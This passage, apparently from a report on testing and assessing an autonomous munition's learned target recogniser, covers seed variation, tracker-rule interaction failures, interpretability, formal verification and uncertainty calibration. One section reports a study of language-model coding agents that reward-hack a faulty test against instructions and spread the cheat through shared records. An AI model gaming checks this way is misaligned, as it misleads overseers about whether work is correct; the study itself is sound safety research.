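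Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs and changed only the random seed. On the ordinary test the networks averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores were not a useful guide to which networks would do best on the pixelated photographs. The researchers also trained 30 versions of a larger classifier, which did better overall but showed the same pattern. These averaged 86.2 per cent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, when the contrast was greatly changed.

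Networks with almost the same accuracy can label individual pictures differently. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracies of the 50 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two networks picked at random gave different labels to 51 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase reflects more errors, since two networks that are both wrong can be wrong in different ways. The disagreement matters for the munition because two recognisers with the same error rate may endanger different vehicles.

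The study also tested ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For two of the versions, the study compared the scores with how often patients had the disease. The relationship was nearly identical in both versions for the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly between them for the new one. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 could then correspond to different rates of disease in different versions, but only after a change of camera.

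Later research has found similar variation elsewhere. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that differences between seeds increase the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layer of a small language model and retrained it, 80 times for each mix of training data. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the mix, the retrained models fell into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

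Variation between training runs also helps explain why abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The share of runs that succeed may rise gradually with model size, but researchers who train only one model of each size see a jump when they first get a successful one.

To test a recogniser, the munition's developers might train ten versions on the same images with different seeds and compare them on snow, smoke and pictures from a new camera. Where the ten disagree, the training images don't determine the answer, and a good result from the version they chose may be partly luck. Agreement is weaker evidence that the recogniser is reliable. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions, and ten retrained versions would probably all have learned to use the ink.

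### When every component meets its specification

The same problem arises between components, where an assessor can trace it step by step. Suppose passing shadows made the munition's decision switch back and forth between yes and no, so the developers had the tracker average each object's last 30 scores, which cover one second of video. The rule now compares that average with 0.9.

A tank drives along a road and scores 0.96 in every picture. A lorry crosses its path and hides it from the camera. The tracker expects a vehicle at that spot, finds one, and adds the new sighting to the tank's record. The recogniser gives the lorry a score of 0.20, which is correct, but most of the scores in the average still come from the tank. After k pictures of the lorry, the average is

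((30 − k) × 0.96 + k × 0.20) / 30.

The average is therefore 0.935 after one picture, 0.909 after two and 0.884 after three. The rule permits an attack on the lorry for two pictures, or a fifteenth of a second, which is long enough if the munition commits to an attack as soon as one is permitted. Averaging over three seconds would smooth out more shadows, but the rule would then permit an attack for seven pictures.

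Each part met its specification. The recogniser scored both vehicles correctly. The tracker confused them, but its specification might allow that in 2 of every 100 crossings. The rule compared the average score with 0.9, as specified. The system failed because it relied on an unwritten assumption that all the scores in one average belong to one vehicle.

This failure needs no recognition error, so an assessor cannot predict it from the recogniser's error rate. Even if the recogniser mistakes only 2 lorries in 100 for armoured vehicles, wrongful attacks on lorries could be more common than that. The failure's frequency depends on how often vehicles cross, so the same munition could be fairly safe in a desert but dangerous in a town. The developers could have the tracker report any close crossing, and have the rule block an attack until a full second of new scores has come in. The munition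 might then rarely attack on a busy road, but that failure would not harm civilians.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) describes the general pattern, drawing on Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, such as the munition's tracker and rule, there is no slack between the parts, so an error in one directly affects the next. UNIDIR also warns that backup features can cause accidents, because they add parts that may interact. The averaging that stopped the flicker is a small example of this.

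According to Perrow's theory, serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. UNIDIR compares it with a more optimistic theory, based on organisations such as aircraft-carrier crews, which handle dangerous technology with few accidents. Perrow's theory doesn't give the frequency of accidents, which an assessor has to estimate. But the optimistic theory depends on people noticing small faults and correcting them in time, and nobody can do that in the fifteenth of a second after the lorry appears.

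### Several weapons or agents together

A group's emergent behaviour can be useful. Krakauer and colleagues cite flocking, in which each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock steers round obstacles. Trusilo suggests that a swarm of drones could likewise become more reliable even as each drone becomes less predictable. That may be true if reliability means completing the mission. But the legal principle of distinction applies to every attack, so a swarm that nearly always achieves its objective must still be judged by what each drone strikes.

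Some of the most detailed evidence on groups comes from software agents unrelated to weapons. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a language model session that wrote a computer program. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave the agents problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed, and forbade them to write code just to satisfy that test.

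Among agents that worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it held only honest work. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one cheater planted in each, and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

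The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of contagion than the difference between 44 and 2 per cent, which could arise because neighbours have something else in common, such as a problem that is easy to cheat on. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

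The models behaved very differently once they could see one another's work, even though their parameters hadn't changed, so tests of a single munition are weak evidence about a group that exchanges data. The percentages don't apply to the example munition, because it contains no language model and has no instructions to disobey, Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The findings would apply more directly to weapons whose coordination depended on language models reading one another's messages.

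Shared labels can do harm even without anything like cheating. Suppose that three munitions watch the same truck, that each has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle, and that an attack requires two of them to agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful permission is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 850. Now suppose that a munition which receives the label "armoured vehicle" from another simply adopts it. One mistake is then enough, and the chance becomes 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or about 1 in 17. A safeguard that should have made the error much rarer than with a single munition has made it three times as common. Copying isn't the only danger, either. Three munitions with the same frozen recogniser and similar views of the truck may well make the same mistake without exchanging any messages.

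### The Patriot incidents and what learning adds

Complex weapons without learning systems have also surprised their makers, so engineers may object that the problem is not special to systems that learn. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot classified aircraft and missiles by rules that people had written. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Contributing factors included broad criteria for recognising such missiles, a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly, a battery operating without its full communications, the crew's training and the firing procedures.

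The objection is largely right. The attack on the lorry doesn't depend on learning either, because a hand-written recogniser that gave the same scores would have led to the same attack. But learning makes such behaviour harder to find and correct. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, whereas a trained recogniser has no written criterion for "armoured vehicle", and methods for reading its internals are still limited. Engineers can also list the connections between the tracker and the rule, but many features inside the network may affect one another, and nobody would have thought to list the possibility that an elephant could change the label of an object it doesn't touch.

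An engineer can usually narrow one written criterion without changing the others, but retraining a network may change its response to any picture, including those it handled well before. A frozen network usually gives the same output when the same input is replayed, so randomness, which UNIDIR gives as another reason learning systems are unpredictable, usually doesn't apply to it.

### Component, integration and group tests

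In a component test, the assessor keeps the object the same and varies its surroundings. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. For the munition, engineers could take several hundred pictures of lorries, add a tank elsewhere in each, and look for lorries whose scores go up. They can run thousands of these comparisons cheaply and repeat them on retrained versions of the recogniser.

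An integration test runs the recogniser, the tracker and the rule together and records everything they pass to one another. The best source of test cases is a list of what each part assumes about the others. For example, the assumption that an average contains only one vehicle's scores suggests a test in which vehicles cross. There are soon too many combinations of conditions to test them all, since ten conditions that are each present or absent give 1,024. Six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two of those conditions, but engineers who test only pairs could miss the attack on the lorry, which requires three conditions at once: a crossing, a hidden tank and a series of high scores beforehand.

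A group test runs several copies of the complete software and lets them exchange messages, usually in a simulator. In Vaid's design, which is a good model, engineers plant one wrong label, count how many munitions adopt it, and repeat the run with sharing switched off. Reid complains that most simulators are very realistic but leave out the unexpected, and would give up some realism for scenarios that nobody scripted. This is a sensible way to discover problems but a poor way to estimate how often they occur, so engineers should reproduce anything they find under more realistic conditions.

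| Test | What runs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The recogniser, or another part, alone | Scores that change with the surroundings; disagreement between retrained versions | A tank's scores counted towards a lorry |
| Integration | The whole software of one munition | Errors that arise although every part meets its specification | Labels copied from other munitions |
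| Group | Several munitions exchanging messages | One munition's mistake spreading to others | Rare cases, because each run is slow and costly |

A failure in a group test may also be hard to trace, which is a reason to do the component and integration tests first. Those earlier tests can't replace the group test if the munitions will share data in service. Even a thorough group test covers only weapons that the engineers can run, and opposing states are unlikely to share their software for a joint test. UNIDIR cites the "flash crashes" on financial markets, where trading programs interacted at great speed in ways nobody had intended, and weapons on opposing sides could interact in a similar way.

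## Try to trace and prove behaviour from inside the network

Tests show how the munition behaves only in the cases engineers try. Its designers can read every parameter of the recogniser, so they might hope to work out how it behaves in other cases by examining the network itself. They can trace how the network arrived at a particular output, or try to prove that no input of a stated kind will produce a particular error. Both methods have had successes, mostly on narrower questions than an assessor of the munition needs to answer.

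### Why the parameters don't reveal the behaviour

In many networks, a unit outputs the weighted total of its inputs if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU and write its output as max(0, total). For any given picture, each unit is either on, meaning it outputs its total, or off, meaning it outputs zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network's raw output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Another picture may switch some units on and others off, and a different sum then applies.

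A network with 300 of these units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns of on and off, each with its own formula. A designer who knows the parameters can write down the formula for any one picture, but can't survey all the formulas. By contrast, anyone who reads the munition's hand-written rule, "permit an attack above 0.9", knows what it does with every possible score. The network's formulas also refer only to pixels, not to barrels or wheels. Labelling the units one at a time helps little, since a single unit may help represent several features.

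### Following features to an output

Interpretability researchers try to describe a network's calculation in terms that people understand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a "replacement model" that uses 30 million features to imitate most of the original's units. Few features are active at any one time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers name a feature by reading the text that activates it.

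For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer, and draw the results as an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. Because the replacement never matches the original exactly, each graph includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for the part of the calculation that the features miss. The researchers also delete weak links and group related features by hand, which makes the graph readable but leaves more out.

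In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin. Almost every prompt they investigated involved several routes at once.

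The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure dates from March 2025 and describes one language model, so later methods may do better and results for an image recogniser may differ. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released the software, which lets outsiders trace models whose parameters are public.

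### What a trace is worth to an assessor

A similar trace of the munition's recogniser might suggest that a tank's high score came from the dust behind it rather than its barrel. That would be useful to know, because many other vehicles raise dust. The engineers would still have to confirm it, for instance by editing the dust out of the picture and running the recogniser again. If the score stayed high, the barrel might be raising it through another path in the network.

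A trace that finds nothing wrong is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a failure to find problems should lower the suspicion that a model is dangerous only modestly, since their method could easily miss one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the recogniser relies on something dangerous. Suppose also that tracing would reveal this one time in four and would never raise a false alarm. If the engineers trace the recogniser and find nothing, the chance becomes

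(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

Tracing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph in broad terms, and longer to validate that understanding. At an hour each, the 54,000 pictures from one flight would take one person about 27 years of full-time work. Unless most of the reading can be automated, engineers will have to choose which pictures to trace, and the errors and near misses from earlier tests are a sensible place to start.

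### How a proof works

A trace concerns one output. Formal verification, by contrast, covers every input in a stated range at once. Engineers often use it against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. They choose a picture x and a largest permitted change δ, and try to prove that

if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then x′ gets the same label as x.

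A small case shows the steps. Suppose that only the brightness of a picture can vary, by an amount b between −1 and 1, and that the score of a certain tank is

score = 0.95 − 0.03 × max(0, b) − 0.03 × max(0, −b).

The engineers want to prove that the score stays above 0.9. They start by finding limits for each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't fall below 0.95 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.89. This limit is too low to prove the claim, but it is also too pessimistic, because the two units can never both be 1. The engineers therefore split the problem into two cases. The second unit is off if b is zero or more, and the first is off if b is negative. In both cases the score is at least 0.92. The two cases cover every permitted b, which completes the proof.

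The leading tools do the same on a far larger scale. They typically search for a counterexample first, then calculate limits, then split on more units wherever the limits are too loose. A run ends when the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

In the worst case a tool has to split on every unit, and each extra unit doubles the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running it through the network, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns a famously hard kind of puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three yes-or-no conditions, and a solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single unit can check a clause by calculating

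1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. For a puzzle with n clauses, these results add up to n only when the answers solve it. A method that quickly settled every question about networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly as well. This result concerns the hardest cases, and the networks that engineers actually build can be easier.

### Aircraft that must not collide

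Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid one another. Its designers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and wanted to replace it with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 units and used five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) to score five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong left". Earlier versions had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out a fault between the tested points.

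The method proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. Another property took about 110 computing hours to prove for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on four more. For every property, the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300, the number of units, because the method could settle many units without splitting.

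The tool also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the researchers expected retraining to correct this. Thirty-five networks broke another requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This turned out to be acceptable, because the requirement hadn't allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The successful proofs covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that aircraft which follow the advice do not collide.

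### What the tools can do now

The tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of 13 tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a combined time limit of six hours. In the main part of the competition, the winner answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions and the runner-up answered 3,108. The runner-up's makers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

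These totals count both proofs and counterexamples, and 1,182 of the winner's answers were counterexamples. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. A deliberately simple tool answered 1,551 of them, while some entrants had removed the easy questions from the sets they contributed. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions were about it, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change.

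The results for image classifiers matter most for the munition. One set of 60 questions, chosen to include many hard ones, was about networks that their developers had trained specifically to make proofs possible. The best tool answered 38 of them. Ladner and colleagues also give results for 10,000 test pictures per network, and the following rows come from those results.

| Pictures | Largest change to any colour value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and proved stable |
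|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A change of 2/255 is hard to see, yet the tool found a proof for the first network on only about two-thirds of the pictures and ran out of time on a further 6.6 per cent. Training for larger changes lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.5 to 57.2 per cent. A recogniser whose behaviour is easier to prove may therefore make more mistakes on such pictures, so an assessor has to weigh ease of proof against accuracy.

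Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check, and a weapons assessor has good reason to ask for such proofs too.

Many verification tools are built for exact arithmetic, but the munition's processor rounds, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the real hardware. Developers who convert the recogniser to 8-bit numbers also need a new proof, because the conversion changes some of its decisions.

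### What a proof about a picture covers

Suppose the engineers prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value can raise the score of a particular truck above 0.9. The proof covers every picture altered within that limit, including any that an enemy might construct. But a passing shadow or a new viewing angle changes pixels by far more than that. One set of questions in the 2026 competition involved camera movement, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A munition flying at 30 metres a second moves a metre between pictures, 100,000 times as far.

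The proof also doesn't establish that the starting label is correct. If the recogniser already mistakes the truck for an armoured vehicle, a proof of stability shows only that it will keep making the mistake when the picture changes a little.

A more useful proof would show that the munition attacks only lawful targets. Nobody can write that requirement as a formula over pixels. In ACAS Xu, "near" and "approaching from the left" are ranges of numbers that the network receives directly. The recogniser receives colour values, and no known formula picks out exactly the pictures that contain an armoured vehicle. If someone found such a formula, the munition could use it and would have little need for a trained network. "Lawful target" is even harder to define, because lawfulness can depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether the crew has surrendered or who is behind the wall beside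 the vehicle.

Other parts of the munition are better suited to proof. "No attack outside the marked area" and "no attack after 30 minutes" can be defined exactly by position and time. Engineers could also try to prove that, after two vehicles cross, the hand-written software never permits an attack until a full second of new scores has arrived. These proofs wouldn't depend on what the recogniser does, although the one about the marked area would still rely on an accurate position sensor.

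### Undecidability does not make a network unpredictable

People sometimes argue on mathematical grounds that no one can ever predict a learning weapon. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. The argument is that if program behaviour is undecidable in general, the behaviour of a neural network must be too.

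Undecidability theorems rule out a single method that works for all possible programs, including programs with unlimited memory and running time, but they don't prevent proofs about a particular program. A frozen recogniser has a fixed number of units and finishes each picture after a known number of steps. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure can settle any question of the kind they studied, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Those questions are NP-complete, so they are hard but decidable.

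An even simpler procedure, in principle, is to run the recogniser on every possible picture and list the scores. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^24,082. That number is finite, but no real computer will ever run them all, and the list still wouldn't show which scores were right. The obstacles are therefore practical ones, namely the amount of computation and the lack of a specification. Better tools and narrower questions can reduce the computation, as the progress on ACAS Xu shows.

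### Whether operators need an explanation

Even if designers can explain only part of what a network does, the people who use the weapon may not need an explanation. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that operators mainly need to know when a system will work and when it won't, which they can learn from training and experience without knowing why. For Wood, the relevant question is whether people can predict what a system will do in a given situation, since nobody can know every situation in advance, even with simple software or human soldiers.

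Wood's argument is strongest for weapons like the example munition. Nobody supervises its flight, so no one would read an explanation in time to stop an attack. An explanation given before launch would have to list every factor that might affect a score, and the list would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Wood thinks explanations can do harm even with a supervisor. A poor one may create false confidence. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced a label, looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Commanders might also assume that explainability is enough and spend less on training operators. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork between people and machines, and argues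 that explaining the system's workings would not have prevented it.

Wood compares the ideal operator to the handler of a combat dog, who can't see into the dog's mind but knows its habits well. The comparison suits a system that stays with one crew for years. It fits the munition less well, partly because a handler can call the dog back. A munition is also destroyed when it strikes its target, so its operator may have seen others like it fly only a few times. The operator would have to get the same familiarity from simulators and test records, and some of that knowledge would go out of date whenever the developers retrained the recogniser.

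Test records also won't show that a recogniser is giving right answers for the wrong reasons until conditions change. Suppose the tests took place on dry ground, where tanks raise dust, and the recogniser learned to rely on the dust. It might find 98 tanks in 100, and its operators would reasonably trust it. Then, in harvest season, it gives a combine harvester a score of 0.93. If the tests included no harvesters, nothing in the record would have warned the operators, but someone who knew the recogniser relied on dust could have predicted the error.

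Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that defence organisations need a clear understanding of what happens inside military AI systems. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a disarmament group named after the treaty provision on legal review, argues that opaque technology makes specific outcomes harder to predict and people harder to hold responsible. It proposes a legal requirement that weapons be explicable. But Lindelauf and Meerveld concede that explanations of object detectors often get worse when the data change. The engineers may therefore get the least reliable explanations in harvest season, when they need them most.

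Wood accepts that explanations help designers and fault investigators, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The munition's engineers can look for the reasons before launch, while there is still time to check them. If a trace points to dust, they can film harvesters and trucks on dry ground and measure how often the scores pass 0.9. The operator then needs only the resulting instruction not to launch the munition over dry fields where farm machinery is working, without an account of the network's features.

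## Measure what the system does not know

The munition's rule treats a harvester and a tank the same if both score 0.93. The developers may have trained the recogniser on thousands of such tanks and no harvesters, but the score does not reflect this. An assessor therefore needs other measurements to judge how reliable a score is for a given kind of object in given conditions.

### Confidently wrong

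In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program to the news site Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, viewed at a slant. The testers then switched to a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson estimated the program's accuracy with the second sensor at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

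These are round figures from one official, and the account gives neither the number of images nor how the program expressed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors. Military Times later wrote that the program had failed in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The obvious remedy is more varied training data, which armed forces find hard to get. Car makers can film pedestrians from any angle, whereas pictures of an enemy's missiles are scarce and often all taken from overhead.

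The program was badly calibrated. A recogniser is well calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 90 in every 100 objects with a score of 0.9 really are armoured vehicles. To measure this, engineers sort labelled test objects into buckets by score and compare each bucket's average score with the share of armoured vehicles in it. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of objects in each bucket:

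Σ_s (n_s / N) × |share_s − average score_s|.

Suppose a recogniser gives 200 objects a score of about 0.95 for being armoured vehicles, and 180 of them are. It gives another 300 a score of about 0.60, and 150 are. The scores are too high by 0.05 and 0.10, so the calibration error, weighted by each group's share of the objects, is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a low calibration error isn't enough. If a tenth of all vehicles are armoured, a recogniser that gives every vehicle 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish armoured vehicles from others.

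The usual fix is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw numbers by a constant before the softmax, choosing the constant that best fits labelled images kept out of training. With raw numbers of 4.0, 1.2 and 0.5, a constant of 2 lowers the score for "armoured vehicle" from 0.92 to 0.70. This corrects general overconfidence, but it can't pick out unfamiliar objects, because it divides the harvester's numbers by the same 2 as the tank's.

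### Separating noise from ignorance

To look for missing knowledge, engineers can compare retrained versions of the recogniser that differ only in their seeds. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. If the engineers average the networks' predictions, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

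total entropy = average entropy of the individual networks + their disagreement.

The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which is how much knowing the true label would tell us about which network to believe. Many researchers interpret this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the other part as aleatoric. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace this interpretation to Gal's 2016 work and call it one of the field's most influential frameworks.

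| Two networks' scores for "tank" | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

In the first two rows the average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each. Two scores of 0.5 mean that the picture is ambiguous to both networks, as it might be if it showed a vehicle a dozen pixels wide in a dust cloud. More training pictures like it would probably not help. The assessor should instead ask for a better view, from a sharper camera, a lower flight path or a second pass.

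With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, each network gives a fairly confident score but the two contradict each other, so the training images don't settle the answer. The assessor should have people label a few hundred pictures of such objects and have the developers retrain the recogniser. Until then, the munition should stay out of areas where these objects are common. The munition would hold fire in both cases, because the average score of 0.5 is below the 0.9 needed to fire, so the split is mainly useful for deciding what the engineers should do next.

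The last row could describe the harvester. If both networks learned to rely on dust, both give it 0.95 and the disagreement is zero. Alamri and colleagues stress that a model can be entirely certain of a wrong prediction. Disagreement between the networks is a useful sign of ignorance, but not a direct measure of it.

### Ensembles, Bayesian approximations and detectors

A group of separately trained networks is called an ensemble. Engineers who use one assume, without any guarantee, that different training runs will go wrong in different ways where the training data are thin. An ensemble also slows processing. A processor that handles 30 pictures a second with one network handles only six a second if it has to run five networks in turn.

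Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the network's parameters, update it with the training data, and average the predictions of all the plausible parameter values:

p(label | picture) = ∫ p(label | picture, w) p(w | data) dw.

These probabilities are correct given the evidence if the starting distribution and the model are right and the calculation is exact. Nobody can do the calculation exactly with millions of parameters, so engineers approximate it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same picture through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs per picture on one set of photographs. Another method, variational inference, learns an average and a spread for each parameter. The approximations do not guarantee correct probabilities, and those that draw random numbers in flight make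 the recogniser non-deterministic.

A detector of unfamiliar input checks whether a picture resembles the training images. It may measure how far the network's internal values lie from those the training images produced, or estimate how probable such a picture is. Engineers can set its threshold so that only one familiar object in 100 raises a false alarm, and this rate should hold while the familiar objects keep coming from the same source. They can't guarantee any rate of detection for unfamiliar objects, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that might turn up. Some detectors are trained on examples of unfamiliar objects, but those examples can't cover everything either. A detector may also miss an unfamiliar harvester because it resembles a familiar tank in the features the detector measures.

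### What a 90 per cent guarantee covers

Conformal prediction offers a general guarantee. It replaces the single label with a list of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90 per cent. Engineers take 99 labelled objects that were not used in training. For each object, they subtract the score of its true class from 1, then sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. If the 90th result is 0.7, the software lists every class that scores at least 0.3 (1 minus 0.7) for a new object. An object that scores 0.55 for "armoured vehicle", 0.40 for "truck" and 0.05 for "background" gets the list "armoured vehicle or truck".

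This follows from ranking the new object together with the other 99. If all 100 come from the same source in no special order, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the list includes its true class. The proof requires only that the objects be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even for a poor network, although such a network will produce long lists.

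The 90 per cent is an average over possible sets of 99 objects, and the rate for one particular set has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. It is also an average over all the objects in view, and those the munition attacks are not a random selection. The guarantee can therefore hold even when most attacks are wrong. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass, of which 50 are tanks, and the munition attacks whenever the list contains only "armoured vehicle". The guarantee allows 100 wrong lists. If every tank gets the right list and the 100 errors are all trucks listed as armoured vehicles, the munition attacks 150 vehicles, and two-thirds of its attacks are wrong.

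Engineers can fix part of this by calibrating each class separately, so that the rate holds for trucks as well as tanks. Even then, one truck in ten may get a wrong list, and lowering that rate to one in 1,000 requires at least 999 labelled trucks. These must be different trucks, because a thousand pictures of one truck are not exchangeable with a picture of another.

The guarantee does not carry over to a new theatre of war, and no recalculation can restore it. Suppose the lists are right for 94 per cent of ordinary vehicles and only 14 per cent of buses, and one vehicle in 20 is a bus. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. In a city where half the vehicles are buses, the rate falls to 0.54, even if the buses look the same as before. New kinds of vehicle, or snow, could lower it further, and engineers could not detect the drop from the old calibration objects. They need labelled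 objects from the new theatre. For the same reason, testers have to measure error rates separately for each terrain.

### Whether the estimates survive a change of conditions

A useful uncertainty estimate would rise as conditions moved away from the training data, so that the munition held fire more often as its accuracy fell. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how uncertainty estimates respond to such changes. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections of photographs and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared plain softmax scores, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks, and repeated much of the work on text and advertising data.

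The estimates got worse with every method as the distortion grew. Good calibration on ordinary test pictures did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary pictures and small changes but did worse than ensembles and dropout on larger changes, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger group. Enlarging a single network did not help as much under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage came from having several networks and not just more parameters.

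The ranking did not hold for every dataset. On small images of handwritten digits, variational inference coped best with rotated and shifted pictures, although it was the least accurate on normal ones. Most methods gave confident answers when the digit classifiers were shown letters, even though, as with the harvester, no class on the list was right.

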